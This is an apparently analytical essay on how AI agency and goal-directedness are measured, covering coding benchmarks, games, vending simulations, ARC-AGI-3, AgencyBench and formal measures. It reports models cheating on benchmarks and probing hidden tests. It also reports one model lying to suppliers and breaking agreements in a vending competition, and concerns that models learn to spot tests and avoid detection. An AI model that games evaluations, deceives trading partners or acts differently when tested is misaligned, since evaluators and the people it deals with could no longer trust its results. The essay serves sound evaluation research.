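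The right value to use depends on why someone is asking about agency. An employer who wants to hand over a week's work should prefer the strict rule, since work that only appears finished is no use to them. Someone worried about losing control of AI systems should not be reassured by the low figure, because finding and exploiting a flaw in a test environment takes skill that scores zero under the strict rule.

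Cheating also spoils comparisons between models, because some cheat far more than others and a coding benchmark that didn't check for cheating would favour them. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, the probability of cheating was 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 39 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 78 per cent for xAI's Grok. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the security company Gray Swan tested models on 25 scenarios of its own and found rates from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

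A low cheating rate is good news only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. METR took some comfort from how open GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was, and wrote that it might worry more about a later model that showed much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. This concern has some support. In a November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor found that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of their alignment from tests of their capability, often because the environment looks fake. If companies start competing on cheating rates, the rates could become distorted too.

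### An early experiment with a known true score

It is hard to see exactly when a benchmark score stops being informative, because the quality it stands for is rarely recorded separately. Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this problem in their 2022 study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers often train chat models with a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The researchers replaced the people with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters and used its ratings to train smaller reward models. They then optimised a language model's answers against a small reward model and tracked the scores from both the small and the large one.

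The small model's score kept rising. The large model's score rose with it for a while, levelled off and then fell. When Gao and colleagues generated n answers and kept the one that the small model liked best, the true gain followed a simple curve:

true gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the optimisation has moved the answers away from what the original model would have written. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α describes how useful the small model is at the start, and β describes how quickly it becomes misleading. When reinforcement learning was used instead of selection, the curve was d × (α − β × log d).

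Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The true gain then peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of 60,000 raises d to about 3.2 and lowers the true gain by about a third, to 0.66, while the small model's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues found that the true gain fell later and more gradually with larger reward models, trained on more data.

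Later researchers found ways to reduce the problem. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2023) scored each answer with several reward models, then either used the lowest score or penalised answers whose scores varied between models. This almost eliminated the problem when the scores were used to select among answers. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that using several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because all the models can make the same mistake.

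The coding benchmarks haven't shown a fall like this. In METR's merge study, maintainers' acceptance rate rose along with the test scores, though perhaps more slowly. One likely reason is that it is harder to get a high score by accident from a program that runs the code than from a model that predicts what people would like. But the experiment didn't include deliberate manipulation of the score, and GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to uncover hidden tests are close to that.

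### Telling real improvement from distortion

Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had the true score alongside the proxy. Someone who has only a rising benchmark score needs a substitute for the true score, and the right substitute depends on what might have gone wrong.

Fresh tasks are the natural way to check whether a model is relying on memory. If it gets 80 per cent on old problems and 60 per cent on new ones of the same difficulty, about 20 points probably came from having seen the old ones. Matching the difficulty is hard, though. The best score on SWE-bench Pro started far below the scores on SWE-bench Verified, but the tasks were also harder, so the drop alone could not show how much memory had contributed. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately, as in its own benchmark GDPval, but outsiders can't check private tasks for the kinds of fault that turned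 up in both public benchmarks. New tasks of the same kind also won't reveal narrow training, since a model that has practised thousands of cybersecurity contests should do well on the next one.

We need a second measure, based on different work, to detect narrow training. The Center for AI Safety's Remote Labor Index uses jobs from freelance sites. IT Brew reports that the best agent could complete 2.5 per cent of them in the autumn of 2025, and that the best models did passable work on about a fifth a year later. This suggests that recent progress extends beyond coding tests, although a fifth is far below the 80 per cent on SWE-bench Pro. A second measure can be distorted in the same way as the first. The Center's researchers first noticed cheating on these freelance jobs, where an agent might use an image generator to fake a three-dimensional rendering.

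Faulty scoring and cheating are easier to catch when experts look at the work itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents score substantially lower when METR judges the result as a whole instead of relying on a scoring program. But experts are slow, and they disagree. The maintainers turned down a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted. Their standards may also shift as AI writes more of the code they review.

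METR already combines automatic scoring with human review. For each model, it runs about 1,000 attempts, uses keywords, language models and manual checks to search them for signs of cheating, and has several people examine the suspicious ones before it changes any scores. Reviewers can tell that an attempt broke the rules, but not whether the model would have succeeded without cheating. For GPT-5.6 Sol, finding out would require closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks.

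## Games, simulated businesses and agent benchmarks

A coding benchmark gives the model a description of a problem and tests whether the model has fixed it. This leaves out much of what people associate with agents, such as navigating an unfamiliar place or pursuing one goal for weeks. Games and simulated businesses test more of these abilities, and people on both sides of the argument about AI agency have cited them.

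### Claude and Pokémon

In February 2025, David Hershey, who works at Anthropic, began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts to finish Pokémon Red. The game doesn't require quick reactions. Players explore towns and caves, train creatures, and win badges by beating gym leaders. Hershey did not program a route for Claude. He told Engadget (*Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*) that doing so would only have tested how well Claude follows rigid instructions.

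Claude could keep notes, and an overlay helped it make sense of Pokémon's pixel art, but it saw only still frames. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* explains that it had to work out its position again after every move and couldn't hear the sound the game makes when a character walks into a tree. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* judged that Claude played worse than a six-year-old. On its second attempt, Claude got through the Mt. Moon cave and won two badges.

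On the third attempt, Claude got stuck in the same cave and let all its Pokémon faint on purpose, because the game then returns the player to a Pokémon Center. This was resourceful, but Claude then deleted all its notes on Mt. Moon, as if it had found its way through. The deletion can be read as a failure to keep track of a plan, or as a sensible step after Claude mistook where its character was, which would make it a failure of perception.

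Sceptics, including Wyeth, took the poor results as evidence about agency, because the game mostly requires a long series of reasonable decisions and models seemed to win only with elaborate scaffolds. Others blamed vision. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist quoted in NYU's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge*, said that a language model must first work out what the pixels mean. A commenter on *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* compared that model's play with its programming and named vision as a big factor. The comparison is useful because both activities require planning and recovery from mistakes, although developers also train models far more heavily on code.

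*Research Notes*, an account of running three models on Pokémon Red, stresses how much the results depend on the scaffold and tools. Google's Gemini beat Pokémon Blue in 2025 with good scaffolding, according to *On getting unstuck*, while Claude took until May 2026 to beat Red. So the order in which the two models finished is weak evidence of which was the better agent.

By the time Claude won, its scaffold gave less help in some ways. A commenter on *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* recalled that earlier versions had included hints about the visuals, more general advice, and a "Critic Claude" that regularly reviewed the main model's actions to stop it getting stuck. The win is more impressive without these aids. *On getting unstuck* attributes the win to steady gains in memory, spatial reasoning and avoiding tunnel vision, and partly to new tools such as saving a screenshot for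 later.

*I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, by qingze, quotes figures from Anthropic that clearly show the improvement in memory. After 14,000 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was stuck in the second town with 31 files of notes, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. At the same point, Claude Opus 4.6 had three badges and ten organised files, including one of lessons from its own failures. Keeping useful notes is part of pursuing a goal over time, so this looks like a gain in agency as well as in vision.

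Newer models have gone further. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* reports that Claude Fable 5 beat FireRed, a 2004 remake of the game, with a minimal scaffold that supplied only images. OpenAI reports the same of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic didn't publish its protocol, and qingze's independent attempt got only as far as the first badge. Sceptics can no longer use the game as an example, but these wins don't show what held earlier models back, because vision, memory and planning all improved between versions.

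### Vending machines

The safety company Andon Labs tests whether a model can keep a business going. In its simulation Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a vending machine for a year. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, and goes bankrupt if it misses ten days of payments. It searches the internet for suppliers, bargains with them by email, and sets prices while demand changes with the weather and season. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and some deliveries arrive late.

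A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, but the agent can see only about 69,000 tokens at once, so it needs notes and reminders to use what it learned months earlier. The score is the final bank balance, and Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports the average of five runs. A business can fail long after the decision that ruined it, because even an agent that never sold anything could pay the daily fee for 250 days.

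A bank balance is an objective score, but a model can raise it through conduct that few owners would want. In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs had three models run competing vending machines on the same simulated street and let them email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. According to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), it broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers. A model that plans just as well but keeps its word might earn less and so look like a weaker agent.

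Anthropic and Andon Labs tried something similar with real goods in Project Vend. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. AI agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, customers could request items over Slack, and Andon Labs restocked the machines for a fee. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the model in Project Vend could research suppliers, handle requests, set prices and manage stock. The first phase still made no profit because of accumulated mistakes and discounts that customers could exploit.

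The discounts could be a sign of weak agency. A competent shopkeeper remembers that the shop has to make money, and this model apparently stopped acting on that goal when a customer pressed it. But developers train chat models to help whoever is talking to them, and a discount helps the customer. If the model was trying to please people, it may have been pursuing a goal quite effectively, though not the one Anthropic had set. Wyeth would probably still see the discounts as weak agency, since he counts resistance to other people's bad arguments as part of agency.

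Claude Opus 5's behaviour shows that a more recent model can bargain hard, at least in a simulation. It doesn't explain the earlier discounts, because the model, the setting and the customers were all different. A better test would keep the same model and shop and change only the instructions about discounts. If one clear sentence stopped the discounts, that would show the model had already been able to refuse them. Researchers studying goal-directedness have designed experiments that separate willingness from ability in this way.

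### ARC-AGI-3

A model that plays Pokémon Red may have been trained on many guides to the game. The ARC Prize Foundation tried to remove this advantage with 135 new puzzle games, 110 of which it keeps private. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) divides agentic intelligence into exploring an environment, modelling how it works, setting goals, and planning and executing actions.

Each game is turn-based and takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. A player has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo button, and a click on a chosen cell. The games contain no words or familiar symbols, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. A player might have to press keys to find out which object moves, notice that it can't pass through some colours, and guess that it should reach a particular shape. Later levels combine rules that the player learned in earlier ones.

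The foundation calls goal-setting a cornerstone of autonomy, but the games test only a narrow form of it. The instructions include "Your goal is to win", so the model has to work out what winning involves but doesn't have to decide what is worth doing. This resembles a new employee working out what a vague manager wants, and falls well short of the goal-setting involved in starting a company.

The score rewards players who learn with few actions. For each completed level it is

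level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

where the human figure is the median number of actions among the test players who finished that level. The foundation caps the ratio at 1.15. A model that needs 20 actions where the human baseline is 10 earns 25 per cent. Later levels carry more weight, and in a game of five levels the first one counts for only a fifteenth of the total. A model that finished just the first level of every such game, using 3.65 times the human number of actions, would score

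(1 ÷ 3.65)² ÷ 15 ≈ 0.005

or 0.5 per cent. Thinking costs nothing under this rule, which counts only moves in the game.

The foundation says that humans can solve all the games, but it kept a game if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. OpenAI estimates from the public logs that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games, so a model can beat the average tester with a score well below 100 per cent.

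Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, disputes that the 25 public games test exploration. Liew, an independent researcher, claims to have found a way to reach a solution in each one without intelligent strategy, for example by taking one blind action or repeating the same action up to 200 times. The claim needs independent confirmation, and it fits poorly with the foundation's own finding that random play almost never beats a level after the first. In any case, the foundation excludes the public games from its official scores and warns that anyone can get 100 per cent on them by replaying human moves.

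When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led the official list with 0.50 per cent on the semi-private games that the foundation uses to test commercial models. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 about 30 per cent. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On the same day ARC Prize published a second score of 99.9 per cent for the same model on the same games.

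### One model with two scores

The two scores came from different harnesses, or scaffolds. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own memory features, which carry the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and compress long conversations instead of cutting them off.

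In July, OpenAI had complained about the effect of such settings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from its record of moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 42 grids, while one level of a public game takes people about 50 actions. The harness could therefore drop the start of a level before the model reached the end.

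Other comparisons of the same model with and without a richer harness show how much the effect varies:

| Model | Games | Simple harness | Richer harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TR87, a public game | 0.0% | 97.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | BP35, a public game | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | All public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The results for Claude Opus 4.6 used a harness that researchers at Duke University built with a few of the public games in mind. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses mostly measure their designers' ingenuity, and at first planned to keep all harness results off its official list. This argument applies much less to the Provider Adapter, whose memory features are available to any developer for any purpose. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

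Astra's results show how much the score can depend on memory. With the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent, depending on how much reasoning it did. With the adapter, it never scored below 96.7 per cent, even with reasoning turned off. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this lowest adapter score is 34 points above the best Standard result. The article also warns against a comparison that spread widely after the launch, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8. The comparable figure for Astra is its best Standard score, 62.7, which is still a very large improvement.

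Keeping its earlier reasoning would not have given Astra the ability to work out hidden rules and goals, so the adapter result is good evidence that Astra with a working memory can do what these games require. ARC Prize reports that, with the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The Standard result measures how well Astra copes when it has to decide for itself what to write down, which is harder. That skill is also part of agency, as the notes on Pokémon showed, but a system with better memory in everyday use won't often need it.

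For the same reason, the 0.50 per cent in March was weak evidence that models couldn't explore. They lacked something, but it could have been memory. The 99.9 per cent doesn't measure agency in general. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI, and notes that the games have fixed mechanics and definite endings, unlike most of the real world.

### AgencyBench

*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks closer to office work. It has 138 tasks grouped into 32 scenarios. A scenario takes about 90 tool calls (requests to run a command, search the web or edit a file), or roughly 21 per task. In one scenario, the agent builds the board game Gomoku and then adds features to it over five tasks, so an early mistake can cause problems in later tasks.

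When the work doesn't meet the requirements, a language model playing the customer tells the agent which ones it missed and why. A second round of this feedback raised GPT-5.2's pass rate from 28.1 to 53.1 per cent, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 9.4 per cent. A single average would hide this difference in how well the models recover from mistakes. But real customers are rarely so precise, and an agent that can fix the faults it is told about may not be able to find them itself.

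GPT-5.2 had the highest average score, 56.5 per cent. Li and colleagues then reran ten scenarios with two other scaffolds, the software kits that Anthropic and OpenAI offer for building agents:

| Model | Li and colleagues' scaffold | Anthropic's kit | OpenAI's kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8% | 71.3% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4% | 53.5% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
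| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5% | 44.6% | 37.7% |
| MiniMax M2 | 45.8% | 54.4% | 43.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6% | 44.2% | 36.0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that commercial models do best in their makers' own scaffolds, but the evidence is thin. The table includes the maker's own scaffold for only two models, and GPT-5.2's gain of 1.3 points on ten scenarios could easily be chance. GLM-4.6 and MiniMax M2 also did better with Anthropic's scaffold, although Anthropic didn't make them. Li and colleagues suggest that the developers of these two models may have trained them to work with it.

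The table gives much stronger support to the broader point that the choice of scaffold can reverse a ranking. GPT-5.2 leads Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6 points in the neutral scaffold and trails it by 17.8 in Anthropic's. A comparison of models as agents therefore has to specify the scaffold or let each model use its best one.

### Separating what goes into a score

These tests are meant to reveal how well a model plans, but each one's single score also depends on how well the model sees, what it already knows, what it is trying to do and what its scaffold does for it. If a model gets stuck in a cave, sells stock at a loss or fails a puzzle, the cause could be poor planning or any of these other factors.

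To test whether perception limits a model, testers can give it the same game as images and as accurate written descriptions of each scene. If it plays well only from the descriptions, its problem is perception rather than planning. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that perception wasn't what limited models on its games, because Claude Opus 4.6 solved TR87 through the same text interface once it had the Duke harness. But the harness also let the model write programs to search and transform its record of the game, which may have partly made up for poor perception.

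New or private games are the best control for prior knowledge. OpenAI cites a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended, though knowledge of the original game may have helped. ARC-AGI-3's private games are a stricter test, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of invented games in the same style. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened, perhaps by accident, with its two earlier benchmarks. As evidence, it reports that Gemini 3 used the benchmarks' colour code correctly in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the code or named the benchmark.

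To measure motivation, testers need to change the instructions or rewards and keep everything else the same. In the vending competition, they could forbid deception and see how far each model's balance falls. A large fall would suggest that much of the score came from willingness to lie, although part of the fall might come from the difficulty of following an extra rule.

Testers need to change one part of a scaffold at a time. Project Vend's results improved in its second phase, but Anthropic and Andon Labs had introduced a newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new roles together, so nobody can say which of them helped. Testing every combination of these four changes would take 16 versions of the business, which is feasible in a simulation but barely feasible in an office. Four sets of runs would have been enough to separate the two settings in OpenAI's experiment, but OpenAI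 turned both on together in its headline comparison.

Moving from the neutral scaffold to Anthropic's kit raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 20.5 points but lowered GPT-5.2's by 3.9. Testers therefore have to measure a scaffold's effect separately for each model, because even a complete set of runs wouldn't yield one correction that applies to all of them.

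## Measures of goal-directedness

A shop's low final balance doesn't show whether the model running it was bad at the job or was trying to do something other than make money. To tell these apart, researchers need a measure of goal-directedness that is distinct from the score, and they must first define what it means for a program to have a goal.

### The intentional stance

Most attempts to measure goal-directedness start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in saying a system has goals when this helps us predict its behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes two of his strategies for predicting what something will do. Under the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the thing's construction. Under the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will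 do whatever serves those desires.

Newton's laws predict that a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. Describing a goal is more useful for the network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, because a mechanical description of the network is a vast list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal.

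A thermostat is a borderline case of goal-directedness because the rule "if the room is colder than the setting, turn on the heating" is about as short as the goal "keep the room close to the setting", and both predict the same behaviour. Three groups of researchers have expressed the intentional stance mathematically, and their methods each give a different result for the thermostat.

### Comparing an agent with a device

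Orseau and colleagues describe a device by a rule that links its inputs to its outputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues. They work out how well each kind of description predicts a system's actions, then apply Bayes' rule. If the two kinds are equally likely at the start,

probability of an agent = A ÷ (A + D)

where A is the probability that the agent descriptions gave to the observed actions, and D is the probability that the device descriptions gave to them. Each is an average over many possible agents or devices. For the thermostat, A and D are roughly equal, so the answer is about 50 per cent.

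Orseau and colleagues tested this by moving a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their agents each try to reach one of the balloons but sometimes make a wrong move. Their devices react only to their last move and the square in front of them. The scores below are the negative logarithms of A and D, so a lower score means a better prediction.

| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
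|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

Each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the direct route favours an agent by about 940 to 1 and the wandering route by about 98,000 to 1. The wandering route's odds are higher because it was longer and gave more evidence. The formula measures how sure an observer should be that the system is an agent, not how much agency it has, so the higher odds don't mean that the wanderer was more strongly committed to its balloon.

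Another limit is that the formula always divides 100 per cent between the agent and device descriptions, even when neither is useful. In the random case, giving each of the four directions a 25 per cent chance at every step would score 138.6, better than either description, but the formula still gives the device description 92 per cent.

The result also depends on which agents the observer considers. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. With only single-goal agents considered, the triangle looked like a device, scoring 92.1 as an agent and 64.5 as a device (a lower score means a better fit). When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals, the agent score for the same moves fell to 30.3 and the triangle looked like an agent.

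### Changing the consequences

If a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, its behaviour perfectly fits the goal of stopping the water. A method that considers only what the rock actually does could therefore mistake it for an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises this objection to Orseau and colleagues' approach and proposes instead that agents are systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. The same idea underlies the test in which Mr Jones waters his lawn less once the grass needs less water.

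Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go 75 per cent of the time and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.30. An experimenter can now move the cheese, so that it is usually on the left, and see whether the mouse changes direction. A harder test is to leave the cheese alone and change the ice, so that the mouse slips to the opposite side 75 per cent of the time. Going left now gives the 70 per cent chance. A mouse that has only a habit of running towards cheese will keep going right, while one that is trying to get the cheese will learn to go left.

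The experimenter must give the mouse enough trials to discover the change, because a mouse that never adapts may have no goal or may not have noticed that anything is different.

The thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches the cooler on when the room is cold. Kenton and colleagues point out that its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. They say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning. The training process adapts to new consequences, but the finished program generally does not, because its policy is frozen. A language model is also frozen after training, but a tester can describe the new consequences in the prompt, and a model that then acts differently has adapted without retraining.

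*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of "functional agency" on this account and notes that AI researchers generally set looser conditions for agency than people apply to humans. But Kenton and colleagues' definition gives only a yes or no answer, so it can't show that one system is more goal-directed than another.

### How much a goal helps prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) offer a continuous measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They take a possible goal, predict how a system pursuing it would behave, and calculate how much better this prediction fits the system's actual behaviour than a random guess does.

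A system can pursue a goal without being good at it, so they need a prediction for each level of success. For each level, they choose the most random behaviour that would achieve it, because anything less random would involve extra assumptions about the system. This is the principle of maximum entropy, entropy being a measure of randomness. For a single decision, the chance of each action is proportional to

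e^(β × expected utility)

where utility is a number for how well an outcome serves the goal. When β is 0, the system acts at random. As β rises, the system chooses the best action more and more reliably.

In MacDermott and colleagues' version of the mouse example, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the mouse can see it, and there is no ice. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting β is the natural logarithm of 2, which gives "towards" a weight of 2 and "away" a weight of ½, and so predicts the 80 per cent exactly. The measure is the average logarithm of the chance that this prediction gave to the mouse's choice, minus the same figure for a random guess:

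(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because consistent avoidance is no more likely to be an accident than consistent pursuit. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0, as does any system that can't affect whether the goal comes about.

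The score can be read as how much evidence each decision gives for a goal over chance. At 0.19 per decision, 20 decisions would favour the goal by about 47 to 1. The maximum score also grows with the number of decisions, so scores from short and long tasks are not directly comparable.

A thermostat that always turns on the heating in a cold room and never in a warm one faces the same kind of choice as the mouse, and it scores the full 0.69 for the goal of a comfortable room. MacDermott and colleagues' measure compares the goal with random switching, which predicts the thermostat very badly. Orseau and colleagues instead compared the goal with a simple mechanical rule, which predicts the thermostat as well as the goal does. A high score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure therefore shows that the behaviour fits the goal, but not that we need a goal to explain the behaviour.

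MacDermott and colleagues list several advantages of their measure over the earlier causal definition. For example, Kenton and colleagues' procedure can find an agent in one diagram of the mouse but none in another diagram of the same situation, depending on whether the researcher draws the rules of the environment as separate variables. But MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure describes behaviour only in the observed conditions. As long as the ice stays the same, a mouse acting out of habit can get the same score as a mouse pursuing a goal.

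### Separating willingness from ability

The mouse that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19 whether it has a blocked nose and is trying as hard as it can, or has an excellent nose and little interest in cheese. As with the failed shopkeeper, the result doesn't distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of motivation. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) designed the experiments in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* to deal with this problem.

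They test a model's abilities separately on small subtasks, predict how well it would do on a larger task if it used those abilities fully, and compare the prediction with what it actually does:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (predicted result − random result)

Suppose a model earns 60 points on a task where random actions would earn 20 and full use of its abilities would earn 90. Its goal-directedness is (60 − 20) ÷ (90 − 20), or about 0.57. A weaker model that also earns 60, the most its abilities allow, has a goal-directedness of 1.

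All the tasks involve stacking three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall:

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower of two | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Use known heights to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
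| Plan and Execute | Find such an arrangement and build it, despite random errors and distracting text | The abilities for Cognitive Effort, and building a specified arrangement |
| Combined | Plan and build the two towers without knowing the heights | All of the above |

The measurements are noisy, with a typical error of a tenth of the block's height. For an 8-centimetre block, one reading is typically off by about 0.8 centimetres, while the average of 16 readings is off by only about 0.2. A model whose goal is an accurate result should therefore measure each block many times.

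To predict the best result for Information Gathering, Everitt and colleagues first asked each model to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. In each of 10,000 simulations, they then added errors like the model's to the true heights and built a tower from the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of these towers is what the model should achieve if it measures as carefully in the larger task as it did in the small one.

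The eight models tested in March and April 2025 were three versions of Google's Gemini, three of OpenAI's GPT models and two of Anthropic's Claude. Most did not use their abilities fully. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without doing so. Three of its five readings were above 10 centimetres, which is taller than any block could be.

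Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. No model performed perfectly on Plan and Execute, but these two did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built specified arrangements almost perfectly but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the arrangement, so their goal-directedness was lower. Task scores alone would not have shown this difference.

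The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, apart from the Gemini models, when Everitt and colleagues measured how persistently each model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the measure captures something fairly stable about a model, at least on tasks involving blocks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" modestly improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even the encouraged model fell well short of what it could do.

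The length of the conversation did not explain why models measured less carefully in larger tasks. Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block 16 times. A low score would then mean that the model's background goals outweighed the goal in the prompt, which is the only goal the measure covers.

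It also depends on the model performing to its full ability in the subtasks. If the model in the invented example had underperformed there too, its predicted result might have been 75 instead of 90, and its goal-directedness would have been 40 ÷ 55, or 0.73. A model that underperformed equally on everything would score as fully goal-directed. The measure can also understate goal-directedness if a model has all the separate abilities but can't work out how to combine them. Everitt and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, though on three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

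Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers could use the measure in training, either to make models more autonomous or to monitor their goal-directedness. Rewarding a high ratio would be risky, because a model could raise it either by trying harder on the large tasks or by doing worse on the small ones. Developers would need to track performance on both kinds of task.

Everitt and colleagues would like to see tests on hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields before anyone treats goal-directedness as an established property. They also left out reasoning models because these kept making up the environment's replies. Reasoning models now do most long agentic work, so we can infer little about current systems from the 2025 rankings, although the method could still apply to them.

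### Looking inside the model

Subtasks give indirect evidence of what a model can do. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to examine more directly how a model represents its situation. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, move through grids of up to 15 by 15 squares to reach a goal. The model was given the whole grid as text, so it didn't need to explore or remember anything.

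The model chose the best move less often in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Arghal and colleagues then rotated the grids, reflected them, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes don't make the task harder, and none made a significant difference to the model's results. Its choices apparently depended on the layout of the maze rather than on an accidental bias, such as one towards the top right corner.

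When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, which now had no use, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Of the moves that were not the best available, 75 per cent went towards the key. In grids with two equally good routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grids without the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data that keys lead to progress in games. Tests using only the grids with a door could not have established whether the model picked up the key because of the door.

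Arghal and colleagues trained a small neural network, called a probe, to identify what was in each square of the grid from the model's internal activity. The probe was right for about 70 per cent of squares. Its estimates of the model's position and the goal's position were within two squares on average, but it located walls poorly. Arghal and colleagues treat the probe's map as the model's beliefs about the grid. If a move is wrong on the real grid but right on the probe's map, the model may have been pursuing its goal with mistaken beliefs about where things were.

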